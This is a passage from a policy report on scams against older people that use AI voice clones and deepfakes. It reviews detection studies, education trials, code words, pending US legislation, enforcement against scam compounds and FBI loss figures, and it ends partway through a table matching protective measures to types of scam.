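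How well lessons work depends largely on what they teach. Some teach people to look or listen for signs that a video or voice is fake. Others cover the common features of a scam, such as urgency, secrecy and an odd way to pay. People can also learn to check a story through a separate channel, for example by calling a relative back or asking for a family code word.

### Listening for a fake

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial product from ElevenLabs. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same person, listeners judged the speaker to be the same about 80% of the time. They typically made that judgement for only 11% of pairs of different people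 with similar voices, so they were not simply answering "same" for every pair.

In a second experiment, 300 listeners judged whether single recordings were real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, when guessing would have scored 50%. If a mother with this accuracy received 100 real emergency calls from her daughter and 100 fake ones in a clone of her daughter's voice, she would believe 67 of the real calls and 39 of the fake ones. She would dismiss 33 real calls, and more than a third of the calls she believed would be fake.

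A live call might be easier to judge than these recordings, which lasted about five seconds on average. Listeners judged longer recordings more accurately, so Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. But a live call might also be harder to judge. The listeners in the second experiment knew that some voices were fake and had nothing else to think about, unlike a mother who thinks her daughter is in jail.

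In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found that listeners were even worse at telling clones from real voices. The 50 listeners labelled 58% of clones and 62% of real voices as human, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from every recording, which may have made the real voices sound less natural.

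Newer fake voices have not made people much worse at spotting fakes overall, but people have become worse at recognising real speech. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) compared 1,768 players of an online listening game with people who had played it in 2021. Accuracy on fake voices barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, while accuracy on real voices fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. The figure for fakes includes voices from many older systems that are easy to spot. Accuracy was 61.3% on voices from commercial products, which scammers can easily buy.

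Teaching people to listen for fake voices could add to this distrust and lead them to hang up on real relatives who need help, such as a grandson in hospital.

Practice helps a little. *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) found that hearing examples of fake speech improved people's results only slightly. In Müller and Choong's game, which told players the right answer after each round, accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among people who had played more than 15 rounds. Some of that gain may be because weaker players gave up sooner.

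People struggle to recognise AI voices partly because they listen for the wrong cues. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people listened to scam scripts and relied heavily on pauses, filler words and emotion as signs of a human speaker. The AI voices had those too, because the researchers had written "uh" and "um" into the scripts. Listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, though the sample is too small to give that figure much weight.

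### Older listeners and familiar voices

Studies disagree about whether older people are worse at spotting voice clones. Barrington and colleagues found no significant effect of age among listeners aged 18 to 77, but the average listener was 35. Müller and Choong found no meaningful trend when they compared ages 18 to 49. Neither result is a good guide to how well an 80-year-old would do.

In the first experiment of *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function* (Herrmann and Cui, 2025), 60 people aged 54 to 79 mistook computer-generated speech for human speech more often than 58 younger adults did. The gap remained when the researchers removed the high frequencies that older people often can't hear, which suggests that hearing loss didn't cause it. In a later experiment, people who were better at recognising emotion from tone of voice were also better at recognising AI speech, and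 the older group was worse at both. Advice to listen for flat or odd emotion therefore relies on a skill that tends to decline with age. The study used generic Google voices, not clones of real people.

Older people may not be worse at detecting every kind of fake. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, which tested people on a single deepfake video, each ten years of age was associated with a 3.3-point increase in correct detection. *When fakes feel real* found the opposite for still images. People judged AI-generated pictures to be more real than genuine ones, and this tendency was stronger in older adults.

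A mother knows her daughter's voice far better than these listeners knew the strangers' voices, which may help her detect a clone. In *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) asked 47 people to rate recordings and clones of a friend's voice. They tended to find the clone less trustworthy than the recording, or about the same, while listeners who did not know the speaker tended to prefer the clone. People may therefore notice something slightly wrong with a clone of a familiar voice. However, the participants rated the voices calmly, without the pressure of deciding whether to pay bail.

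*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) reports a small experiment that came closer to a real scam. Seven pairs of relatives or friends took part in calls that combined a cloned familiar voice with a trusted caller's number. The researchers found the combination highly persuasive. Fourteen people are too few to estimate how often such calls work, but the result gives little reason to think that knowing a voice is enough protection.

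### Calling back and code words

Calling back is still just as useful. If a mother hangs up and dials her daughter's saved number, the call normally goes to her daughter's phone, however good the voice clone was. Spoofing the daughter's number doesn't redirect calls made to it. Which?'s *Scammers use AI voice cloning to make fraudulent payments* advises using a different phone or waiting at least 15 minutes, because on some landlines a scammer can stay connected after the other person hangs up.

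The daughter may not answer, though, and a scammer can explain this in advance by saying that the police have taken her phone. A family code word can then help, because the scammer would have to know the word to make the cloned voice say it. The FBI recommends agreeing on a code word in advance, and participants in the cloned-voice experiment saw no other immediate defence.

The Senate Special Committee on Aging calls a code word "simple but highly effective". That is plausible, but the committee cites no trial, and apparently nobody has tested whether families with a code word lose less money, or even whether people remember to ask for it. A caller posing as a daughter may say that she has hit her head and can't remember the word. The mother may feel cruel for insisting, or may have forgotten the word herself. A pet's name is a poor choice if the daughter often posts about the pet on Instagram.

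Families could reduce these problems by rehearsing and by agreeing that nobody sends money until they have heard the code word or called back. StaySafeOnline, a public campaign site, offers a demonstration in which an AI voice may cry or yell at the user. This could show people how hard it is to ask for the word at such a moment, but it doesn't show that they will ask for it later. To test that, researchers could randomly choose some families to agree on a code word and, with their consent, phone them months later using a cloned voice. The main result would be how many people asked for the word before agreeing to pay.

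Calling back also can't reveal that a person is invented. Someone considering an investment can look up the adviser in FINRA's free BrokerCheck database, which lists registered brokers and firms, but a scammer may be using a registered adviser's name. The nearest equivalent for a romance that exists only online is to tell a friend about it and listen to what the friend thinks.

### Recognising the pattern

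Public campaigns mostly teach the signs that scams share. The FBI's "Take a Beat" campaign asks people to pause before responding to unexpected requests for money or personal information, and to treat pressure to act immediately as a warning. The FTC also advises people to talk to someone they trust before paying or investing. Like Google's scam-call warnings, this advice focuses on what the person asks for rather than how they sound.

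Some warning signs are less reliable than campaigns suggest. The Senate committee describes any request for payment by gift card, wire transfer, cryptocurrency or cash as "a near-universal indicator of fraud". That is about right for gift cards, but many people wire money to buy a house. A wire transfer that the customer must keep secret from her family is much more suspicious.

Rules based on one script can also go out of date. In *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults*, an interview study in Hong Kong, older people described calls in which a stranger asks them to guess who is speaking, then takes on whatever name they suggest. One interviewee's rule was to hang up, because real friends rarely ask you to guess. This is a good rule, but it doesn't help against a scammer who clones a friend's voice and so doesn't need to ask.

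In AP-NORC's June 2026 survey, *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily*, people aged 60 and over were more likely than younger adults to report daily attempts. This makes it reasonable for older people to treat every unexpected contact as a likely scam, but those who do will miss some calls from doctors and banks.

*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) reports how 644 people in the Chicago area, with an average age of 85.6, responded to a mock scam. The researchers invented a "US Retirement Protection Task Force" and wrote to participants about suspicious activity on files linked to their Social Security and Medicare benefits. A person then phoned each participant up to twice, without using a voice clone.

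| Response | People | Share of all 644 |
|---|---|---|
| Never answered or called | 441 | 68.5% |
| Spoke to the caller but was sceptical and gave nothing away | 97 | 15.1% |
| Spoke without scepticism or gave information | 106 | 16.4% |

Most people avoided the scam by not picking up. Of the 203 who spoke to the caller, just over half cooperated. About 12% of all participants gave personal information, and almost 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. Nobody lost money, and giving four digits is a much smaller step than emptying an account. But real scammers can name a real agency, so Yu and colleagues think their figures are probably too low.

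The people who cooperated had the lowest scores for scam awareness. This suggests that education may help, but it doesn't prove that teaching them about scams would have changed what they did, because naturally cautious people may also read more about scams.

### What trials of lessons have found

The best evidence on lasting effects comes from Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2022), in *Can educational interventions reduce susceptibility to financial fraud?*. They randomly assigned a representative sample of American adults to receive a short online lesson or no lesson. People who took a lesson became better at recognising fraudulent investment offers, but the improvement lasted at least three months only in those who received a reminder.

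The "reminder" in this trial was a second short lesson, which would still be cheap to provide. According to the trial's registration, Burke and Perez-Arce's *Educational Interventions to Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud* (2019), some people began with a video and others with a text. Half of each group would get the other version three months later, and everyone would take another test at six months. Participants judged offers in a survey, with no scammer pressing them, and the sample covered adults of all ages. Several of the researchers work for the FINRA Foundation, which promotes investor education.

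Scheibe and colleagues (2014), in *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, tested warnings on past fraud victims. Some received a warning about a particular scam and others a warning about a different one. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant who had worked as a telemarketer phoned them and pitched a mock version of the first scam. Both warnings made people less likely to accept. The warning about the same scam produced more outright refusals, but its effect weakened over time, while the other warning's did not. Campaigns probably need both prompt alerts about new scams and regular teaching about what scams have in common.

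In more recent trials, people learn through practice. *ShieldUp!* (2025) randomly assigned 3,000 people in India to play a 15-minute game about scammers' tactics, to watch awareness videos and read safety tips, or to play an unrelated game. Those who played the scam game improved more at identifying scams than both other groups, and they kept the improvement 21 days later. The training at first made people more suspicious of genuine offers too, but this wore off. The trial was not specifically about older people.

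*Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (2026) used a language model to simulate online scams for 144 older adults in China. Participants played the target, helped someone else or watched. The researchers report that the simulations raised awareness of fraud and that people learned different things from different roles. The helper role is appealing because it lets people practise without imagining that they have been foolish.

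AI can help teach people about scams, but no trial seems to have tested whether lessons protect older people from fraud that uses a clone of a relative's voice. Heiding and Lermen sent AI-written emails to older volunteers and measured clicks, not the effect of teaching.

These trials also did not show that lessons reduce losses, which would take a much larger study. In Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), 6% of Americans said that they had been scammed in 2025. If a lesson cut this by a fifth, to 4.8%, a trial would need roughly 5,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need far more to detect a fall in six-figure losses, which are much rarer.

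### Cognitive decline and loneliness

A lesson can help only if the person remembers it at the right moment, which is a serious limitation for people with dementia. But most people who fall for scams may not have dementia. Of the 106 people who cooperated in the Chicago experiment, 15 had it. Those who spoke to the caller but stayed sceptical had the highest cognitive scores and the lowest rate of dementia, about 4%. The rate was 14% among those who cooperated, and also 14% among those who never spoke to the caller, perhaps because some people with dementia rarely answer the phone.

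Teaching can still help older people with cognitive decline. *Ability to Detect Digital Risks* compared older adults who took classes on digital safety with a control group. The classes improved scores on one part of the test, media education, regardless of participants' risk of dementia. The gain was mainly in identifying misinformation, which is a different skill from resisting a caller who wants money. For someone who can't retain the advice, a call blocker or a trusted contact is likely to help more.

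The evidence on loneliness is mixed. In Chicago, the people who cooperated were no lonelier than the others. But the FINRA Foundation's *Does One Size Fit All?* found that lonely people, and people who did not already know about the scam, were more likely to respond and lose money. Perhaps the results differ because loneliness matters less in a brief call from a government office than in a scam that offers months of company. Being scammed can also cause loneliness, if the victim falls out with her family over it. A lonely person may benefit more from a weekly visitor than from a leaflet, because many of the checks that campaigns recommend require somebody to talk to.

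Screening could help decide whom to teach first. In *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization*, Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026) found that older Americans in a long-running survey who scored higher on a financial vulnerability questionnaire in 2018 were more likely to report fraud in 2022. A doctor or social worker could use such questions to find people who would benefit from regular contact, though many people with high scores will never be defrauded.

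### Blame and shame

Critics argue that education moves responsibility from companies to victims. If everyone is supposed to know the warning signs, a person who missed them seems solely at fault, and she may be less willing to tell her family, the bank or the police. DeLiema and Kolluri (2025) write in *New Interventions for Older Adult Victim-Survivors of Financial Fraud* that victims often feel a deep shame that makes it hard to ask for help. They also note that very little research exists on what protects older people from fraud, which makes it harder to justify blaming anyone for failing to follow the advice.

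The shame of being scammed can harm victims more than losing the money. By the end of 2025, the FBI's Operation Level Up had contacted scam victims and referred 80 of them for suicide intervention. The Senate committee lists embarrassment among the main reasons victims don't report scams, and a victim who tells nobody may keep paying the scammer.

Supporters can reply that withholding useful advice would not make anyone feel less ashamed. Teachers can explain that scammers are practised professionals and that most people struggle to tell when a voice is cloned. They can also explain what to do after paying a scammer, since a bank is more likely to recover the money if it is told quickly. Nobody appears to have tested whether campaigns worded this way lead more victims to report the fraud.

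The objection is stronger when victims can lose their refund for ignoring a warning, as sometimes happens under the British rule. Banks then have a reason to show warnings even if few customers act on them. Regulators could require evidence that a warning stops some scam payments before a bank can use it to refuse a refund.

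## Prosecution, reporting and national coordination

Supporters of tougher law enforcement want governments to pursue the groups behind the scams, because stopping one attempt leaves the scammer free to make another. If a woman recognises a scam and hangs up, the scammer can call someone else, and if a bank stops a payment, the scammer can try a customer of another bank.

Some of these groups are large businesses, and one division that Gressel and colleagues described had about 300 workers. In March 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens* (Federal Register, 2026), that treats such fraud as organised crime. It attributes the fraud to transnational criminal organisations, forced labour and, in many cases, foreign governments that support or tolerate the groups. The order does not mention AI, so it applies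 equally whether a scammer uses a cloned voice or their own.

Investigators pursuing a scam group need to reach the people who run it. Most of the scam workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed had survived trafficking. Arresting the person who typed the messages may punish another victim, and the organisers can recruit a replacement.

### What existing law covers

American prosecutors mostly charge this kind of crime as wire fraud. They must prove that the defendant took part in a scheme to get money or property by deception, intended to defraud, and used an interstate or international electronic communication, such as a phone call or text message, to do it. The maximum sentence is 20 years, or 30 if the fraud affects a financial institution. Courts can add up to 10 years for telemarketing fraud that targets people over 55.

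The call that Sharon Brightwell received would qualify as federal wire fraud if it crossed a state or national border. Prosecutors would not have to show whether the sobbing voice on the call came from software or a person. As Senate Aging Committee staff point out, no federal law specifically bans making a voice replica for fraud, but using one to steal bail money is already a serious crime.

### What the AI fraud bills would add

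The *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025), a bill in the House of Representatives, would set separate penalties for fraud committed "with the assistance of artificial intelligence". Its prison terms are the same as those in current law:

| Crime | Maximum now | Maximum with AI under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Mail or wire fraud | 20 years and usually $250,000 | 20 years and $1 million |
| Bank fraud | 30 years and $1 million | 30 years and $2 million |
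| Money laundering | 20 years and $500,000, or twice the sum laundered | 20 years and $1 million, or three times the sum laundered |
| Impersonating a federal official | 3 years and usually $250,000 | 3 years and $1 million |

Even the higher fines in the table would change less than they appear to. Federal courts can already fine a fraudster up to twice the gain from the crime or twice the victims' loss, if that is more than the usual limit. Someone who stole $2 million can face a $4 million fine today. For wire fraud, the bill's $1 million limit would raise the maximum fine only when the gain and the loss were both under $500,000.

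Prosecutors would also have to prove that the defendant used AI, which is difficult after an unrecorded phone call. They would have little reason to try if proof of AI use added nothing to the possible prison sentence. The bill's sponsors argue that the law has to keep up with the technology, and the office of Representative Ted Lieu (2025) presents the bill as a way to strengthen penalties. A separate penalty might also show judges that Congress takes AI-enabled fraud seriously. AGORA's *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* lists an earlier version of the bill, from November 2024, as defunct.

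The *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026* (2026), a Senate bill, would create a new crime of posing as someone in a realistic digital impersonation with intent to defraud. It covers invented people as well as real ones, so it could apply to a romance scammer who appears on video with an AI-generated face. It would not apply if the scammer only sent texts, because the bill covers only images and sound.

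The definition also excludes any impersonation that a reasonable person could distinguish from the real thing, so a crude deepfake might deceive a lonely or frightened person and still fall outside it. The maximum sentence for the new offense is three years, compared with 20 for wire fraud, so prosecutors would probably prefer to charge wire fraud whenever they could prove it.

The Accountability Act's provisions on foreign offenders may be more useful. The Act would expressly cover conduct abroad and have the FTC list the ten countries where most of these crimes originate, then seek agreements with their governments. AARP and Microsoft support the bill, according to the office of Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026). It places no new safeguard duties on AI developers, which may make it easier for a technology company to support.

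The *Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act* (2025), also in the Senate, would rely instead on civil enforcement by the FTC. It would ban copying anyone's voice or image with intent to defraud, and giving "substantial assistance" to a person the helper knows, or should reasonably know, is doing so. The second ban could apply to a voice-cloning company that ignored obvious signs of fraud. The bill would do much of what the FTC's stalled extension of its impersonation rule was meant to do.

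The Scam Prevention Act would also require callers and texters to disclose when AI is imitating a human, but scammers would presumably ignore this rule. More usefully, the Act would require the FTC to report each year on the number and types of AI-enabled scams it had identified. This could improve on the FBI's current count, though it would still leave out victims who do not know that a scammer used AI.

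On 3 August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed all three bills as introduced. The NO FAKES Act had got further because the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it in June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

### Whether longer sentences would deter scammers

A longer sentence can deter only people who think they might serve it. Suppose one scammer in 1,000 goes to prison, for ten years. That averages about 3.7 days per scammer. Doubling the sentence raises the average to 7.3 days, while catching ten times as many scammers raises it to 37 days. These numbers are invented, but the criminologist Daniel Nagin, who has reviewed research on other crimes, similarly concludes that the likelihood of being caught deters people much more than the length of the sentence.

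That likelihood seems low for the largest scams. The people behind cryptocurrency investment fraud are "typically located overseas", according to an FBI statement carried by Central Nebraska Today. American police cannot arrest them there without the local government's help, which some governments will not give.

*Consumer Protection*, Bagdoyan's (2026) testimony for the GAO, describes a 2023 police operation against online financial crime that led to over 3,000 arrests and $300 million in seizures across 34 countries. That is a substantial result, but 3,000 people would staff only about ten divisions like the one Gressel and colleagues described.

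Deterrence is more likely to work on accomplices in the United States. Fraudsters depend on networks inside the country to move and launder stolen money, according to a Justice Department report summarised by Orrick (2025). The courier who collected Brightwell's cash had to go to her door in Florida, where local police could have arrested him. Such accomplices already risk up to 20 years in prison under the fraud and money-laundering laws, so more investigators would probably deter them more than a larger maximum fine.

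### Sanctions and raids on scam compounds

Governments can also target the organisers' money and premises. When a country sanctions a person or company, it freezes their assets there and forbids its citizens and banks to deal with them. Under the March executive order, countries that tolerate scam groups could face sanctions, visa restrictions, trade penalties and reduced aid.

In October 2025 the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. American prosecutors charged its chairman, Chen Zhi, over scam compounds that allegedly used forced labour, and sought to confiscate about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth around $15 billion. The company denies wrongdoing. Prosecutors did not need a new law on AI, because the charges were conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China rather than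 the United States.

Raids can close a compound without putting its owners out of business. In October 2025, Myanmar's army raided KK Park, a large compound near the Thai border, and more than 1,500 people fled into Thailand. Earlier that year, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime had reported that scam groups were responding to such pressure by moving to more remote parts of Southeast Asia, and that they were also expanding in Africa, South America and the Pacific. This displacement of the criminals themselves is hard to prevent when a group needs little more than a building, phones and an internet connection.

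A group still loses money and working time when it moves, so raids may reduce fraud for a while, but apparently nobody has measured by how much. Older Americans' reported losses rose by 59% in 2025, but they might have risen faster without raids, so the increase does not show that raids failed.

Raids could also encourage automation. Scam insiders said that trafficked workers cost less than AI, but raids could change that by making workers harder to hold or replace.

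### Thirteen agencies without a shared strategy

At least 13 federal agencies work against scams, and the GAO found that each largely works alone. None of them knew of a government-wide strategy. In April 2025 the GAO recommended that the FBI lead the development of one, and the FBI agreed. By October the FBI had outlined plans for a working group of several agencies, changes to the law, cooperation with companies, and more money for staff, cryptocurrency tracing and AI analysis of its data.

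A shared strategy would need an agreed definition of the problem. At the GAO's request, the FBI estimated that it received about 589,000 scam complaints in 2023, with losses of $10.55 billion, but its complaint form has no field for marking a report as a scam. The Treasury found $200 billion in suspicious activity related to impersonation in banking data from 2021, according to GAO's *Consumer Protection* (2025). Suspicious activity is not the same as money lost, so the two figures cannot be used to tell whether scams are growing. Without a consistent measure, it would be hard to tell whether a national strategy worked.

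Senate Aging Committee staff recommend the National Strategy for Combating Scams Act, which would require the FBI to write a strategy with help from victims, companies and other agencies. Congress is also considering several other bodies and plans. A House subcommittee has backed a task force led by the FTC, although Representative Yvette Clarke warned that the Trump administration was undercutting that agency, FedScoop reported.

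| Bill | Who would lead | What it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| National Strategy for Combating Scams Act | FBI | A national strategy against scams |
| Strategic Task Force on Scam Prevention Act | FTC, with the Justice Department | A task force on digital scams |
| AI PLAN Act | Several agencies | A strategy against financial crime that uses AI |
| Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act | A new task force on AI in finance | A report within a year |
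| Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act | FTC and FCC | An advisory group and model training materials |
| AI Fraud Accountability Act | National Institute of Standards and Technology | A working group on detecting and tracing impersonations |

The House Financial Services Committee approved the AI PLAN Act 52 to 0 in May 2026, according to America's Credit Unions (2026). The Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act, which a House member introduced in February 2025, would set up a task force to study how criminals use fake voices and videos to steal data or get into bank accounts. The task force would recommend protections and new laws, according to PolicyRisk's *Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act*, but banks would not have to adopt any of them under the bill. The bill's focus on account access may leave out customers who send the money themselves.

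If Congress passed most of these bills, the government would have several new groups studying overlapping problems. The GAO wants a strategy to prevent this kind of overlap. The executive order called for another group, a unit within an existing National Coordination Center that would direct federal work against foreign scam groups, and for an action plan by early July 2026. Treasury officials told the GAO that a fully coordinated law-enforcement strategy might be difficult to carry out because so many agencies have overlapping duties.

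Supporters of national coordination point to Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre, where government, police, companies and consumer groups share information. The Australian government credits the centre with a 13.1% fall in reported scam losses from 2022 to 2023. However, the centre opened in July 2023, so it can account for at most part of the fall. Reported losses also depend on how many victims report them.

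### Reporting once, and getting an investigation

An American scam victim may have to choose between reporting to the FBI, the FTC, a state agency or the local police. The ReportScams.gov Act, which the committee staff also recommend, would create one website that sends each report to the right agencies. Victims would get a tracking number and a list of the agencies that had their report.

Speed is probably the portal's greatest benefit. In the two $50,000 cases in the FTC's report to Congress, an FBI team got the receiving banks to freeze the money. A portal that alerted such a team immediately could improve the chances of a freeze, if the team had enough staff to act on the alerts. The FBI's complaint centre already receives almost 3,000 complaints a day, according to the *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). The portal would not help victims who are too ashamed to report or who still believe the scammer.

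Many people who report fraud never get an investigation. Victims often complain that their case is too small for federal agents and too complicated for local police (Reddick, 2026, *House passes bill to equip local law enforcement with scam-fighting tools*). The GUARD Act would let police spend existing federal grants on fraud analysts, training and software that traces cryptocurrency. They could also appoint a contact for banks, to help a teller who suspects a scam reach an officer who understands it.

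The House passed the GUARD Act on 15 September 2026. The bill relies on existing grants, so a police department that hires a fraud analyst may have to give up something else. But the bill addresses the shortage of investigators more directly than a higher maximum fine would.

### Operation Level Up

The FBI can sometimes interrupt a scam even when it cannot arrest anyone. In January 2024 it started Operation Level Up, with help from the Secret Service, to find and phone current victims of cryptocurrency investment scams. Agents identify victims through social media, public records of cryptocurrency transactions and complaints to the FBI, according to the Senate staff report and TribLive's *FBI tries new tack to thwart crypto crimes*.

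Public blockchains, the shared ledgers on which many cryptocurrencies run, make this kind of search possible. They show every transfer between addresses but not who owns the addresses. Suppose a retired teacher reports the address she sent her savings to. Investigators see that the money moved on to a second address, which also received payments from 40 other addresses. Some of those payments came from exchanges, companies that sell cryptocurrency and usually check their customers' identities. With the right legal authority, investigators can ask the exchanges who those customers are, and may find victims who have not yet realised they were defrauded.

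By the end of 2025, agents had notified more than 8,100 people, 77% of whom did not know they were being scammed. Some were about to cash in retirement accounts or sell their homes to send more money. The FBI estimates that the operation saved victims over $511 million, or about $63,000 for each person notified.

That estimate is much less certain than the number of people notified. The Senate staff report gives no method for it and no breakdown by age. Any such estimate depends on guessing what people would have done without the call. If agents reach a man who has sent $60,000 and plans to send another $150,000, they may save the whole $150,000. But his bank might have stopped the payment anyway, or he might ignore the agents and send it. Sullivan notes in *Operation Level Up* that victims don't always break off contact even after reporting a scam themselves.

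The FBI could test the estimate. When agents have more names than they can call in a week, they could choose at random whom to call first, then use blockchain records to compare how much money the people called first and those called later went on to send. This would not require agents to delay any warning longer than they already do.

Scammers often pose as federal agents, so an older person who has learned to distrust unexpected official calls may hang up on a real agent. An FBI supervisor told reporters that the first conversations can be delicate. The safest response is to look up the local FBI office's number and call back, and agents could suggest this at the start of every call.

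Operation Level Up is also small compared with the problem. Its estimated savings, if accurate, average about $255 million a year, while Americans of all ages reported losing more than $8.6 billion to investment fraud in 2025. The method works best when payments leave a public trail, so it would not have found Brightwell, who paid in cash.

### Recovering money without an arrest

Tracing can also help the government seize money after a scam. In June 2025 American authorities announced a civil case over about $225 million in cryptocurrency linked to investment scams. The Secret Service and the FBI had used blockchain analysis to follow the money, according to the FBI's *Seizure of approx. $225MM worth of cryptocurrency related to Crypto Confidence Scams* (2025).

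In a civil forfeiture case, the government sues to take property. It has to show that the money probably came from crime, but it does not have to convict or even arrest the owner, which helps when the scammer is in a country that will not extradite him. Investigators still need someone who can freeze the money, such as an exchange or the company that issues the currency. They may fail if the scammer first moves the money to a service that ignores American courts.

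Forfeiture could make scams less profitable, but seized money does not automatically go back to victims. The executive order asked the attorney general to recommend, within 90 days, whether to set up a programme that would pay victims from funds seized from scam groups. Victims would still have to prove their losses, and they might receive nothing if agents never traced their money.

Some victims owe tax on money they no longer have. A person who withdraws $200,000 from a retirement account generally has to count it as income, even if she sends it all to a scammer. Until 2018, victims could usually deduct theft losses from their taxable income, but most can now do so only under a narrow exception. The committee staff want Congress to restore the deduction, which would stop a tax bill from adding to the loss but would not prevent any fraud.

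## Which measures reach the scams that cost older people most

A few kinds of scam account for most of the money older people lose to fraud, so a measure that works well against other kinds can save them very little. In 2025 older people complained to the FBI about phishing more than anything else, over 48,000 times, but it accounted for only about 1% of their losses. Investment scams led to about a third as many complaints but accounted for 45% of the losses.

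| Type of scam | Complaints from older people | Losses | Average per complaint | Change in losses since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 16,926 | $3,519 million | $208,000 | +92% |
| Technical support | 21,333 | $1,041 million | $49,000 | +6% |
| Romance and family emergencies | 10,188 | $584 million | $57,000 | +50% |
| Business email compromise | 4,566 | $568 million | $124,000 | +48% |
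| Government impersonation | 8,628 | $413 million | $48,000 | +99% |
| Personal data breach | 11,705 | $324 million | $28,000 | +28% |
| Lotteries, prizes and inheritances | 2,785 | $136 million | $49,000 | +80% |

In a technical support scam, someone claims that the victim's computer or account has a problem and offers to fix it. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive, a supplier or another business contact to divert a payment. Some of the money lost to business email compromise may belong to an employer rather than the older person.

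Investment scams also accounted for nearly three-fifths of the recent increase in older people's losses, with losses to these scams rising by $1.69 billion in a year. About $2.76 billion of older people's investment scam losses in 2025 involved cryptocurrency.

The FBI's AI tag overlaps with these scam types. If a retired man reports losing money to a fake investment he saw in a deepfake video, the FBI counts the loss under both investment scams and AI, so adding the two totals would count it twice. Among victims of all ages, complaints that mention AI made up about 7% of investment scam losses, 2% of losses in the romance category, and 1% of losses to technical support and government impersonation scams.

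The FBI includes family emergency scams, which it calls "distress" scams, in its romance category. Victims of all ages reported losing just over $5 million to distress scams in 2025. That is surprisingly little for the scam most closely associated with voice cloning, though people who hand cash to a courier may be more likely to call the local police than to file a complaint with the FBI's internet crime centre.

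Preventing a tenth of older people's investment losses would have saved them $352 million in 2025, about as much as preventing every loss in which their complaint mentioned AI. AI-enabled fraud probably costs more than those complaints show, but much of it is likely to be investment fraud too, and a measure against investment scams could reduce those losses whether or not anybody noticed the AI.

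### How scammers make contact and collect the money

The FTC's October 2026 report to Congress has better figures on how scammers reach older people and how victims pay. It also ranks investment scams first, at $1.06 billion in 2025. Government impostors took $448 million, business impostors $422 million and romance scammers $384 million, according to Almazora. Business impostors most often claimed to be banks.

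The FTC and the FBI receive different complaints and classify them differently, so their figures for the same type of scam can be far apart. For 2024, the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) put older people's losses to technical support scams at $159 million, while the FBI recorded $982 million.

Scams that began on social media cost older people the most, $750 million in 2025, about 12 times as much as in 2020. Investment scams made up 56% of that, or about $420 million, which is roughly 40% of all the investment scam losses older people reported to the FTC. The true share could be higher than 40%, because some people do not say how a scam began. But the 40% includes scams that began with fake profiles and private messages, which advertiser verification would not reach.

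Scams that began with a phone call took less money in total than those that began on social media, but the median loss was higher, at $3,000 compared with $599. In 2024, people aged 80 and over reported far higher losses to scams that began with a call than to scams that began in any other way. A rule for social media companies may therefore greatly help a 65-year-old investor but do little for an 85-year-old who mostly uses a landline.

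Older people most often report paying scammers by credit card, but they lose the most money through bank transfers ($1.03 billion) and cryptocurrency ($603 million), which together make up more than half of reported losses. Both kinds of payment can empty an account quickly and are hard to reverse (Money Talks News, *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older*, 2026).

Cryptocurrency accounts for about 56% of older people's losses in the FBI's data and about 20% in the FTC's. Part of the gap probably comes from how each agency counts. A woman who transfers money from her bank to an exchange, buys bitcoin and sends it to a scammer may tell the FTC that she paid by bank transfer, whereas the FBI tags any complaint that involves cryptocurrency. Her bank's best chance to hold the money is at that first transfer, which the British refund rule would not cover.

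The FBI attributes $257 million of older people's 2025 losses to cryptocurrency kiosks, about 3% of the total and less than the $335 million estimated from 2024 age shares. Couriers who collect cash or gold are involved in far fewer complaints, but the average loss is much larger. The FBI counted about 725 such complaints from people of all ages, with losses of $312 million, an average of about $430,000.

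### Matching measures to scams

The next table lists measures that could interrupt each of the costliest scams. It also includes family emergencies, because of their connection with voice cloning. The grades describe the best evidence for each measure:

- **A:** a trial or natural experiment with older people. In a natural experiment, researchers use the fact that a rule reached some places or firms before others, or affected them more.
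- **B:** a trial or natural experiment with the general public.
- **C:** figures from the body that runs the measure.
- **D:** no outcome data.

A high grade does not mean the measure had a large effect. "Indirect" means the study did not report separate results for that scam.

| Scam and older people's losses | How scammers make contact | How victims pay | Measures that could interrupt it | Best evidence |
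|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, $3.52 billion | Social media, advertisements, texts, dating apps | Bank transfers, cryptocurrency | Advertiser and licence checks, holds, refunds, lessons, FBI calls to current victims | Holds: A (indirect). Lessons: B. Refunds: B (indirect). Advertiser checks, FBI calls: C |
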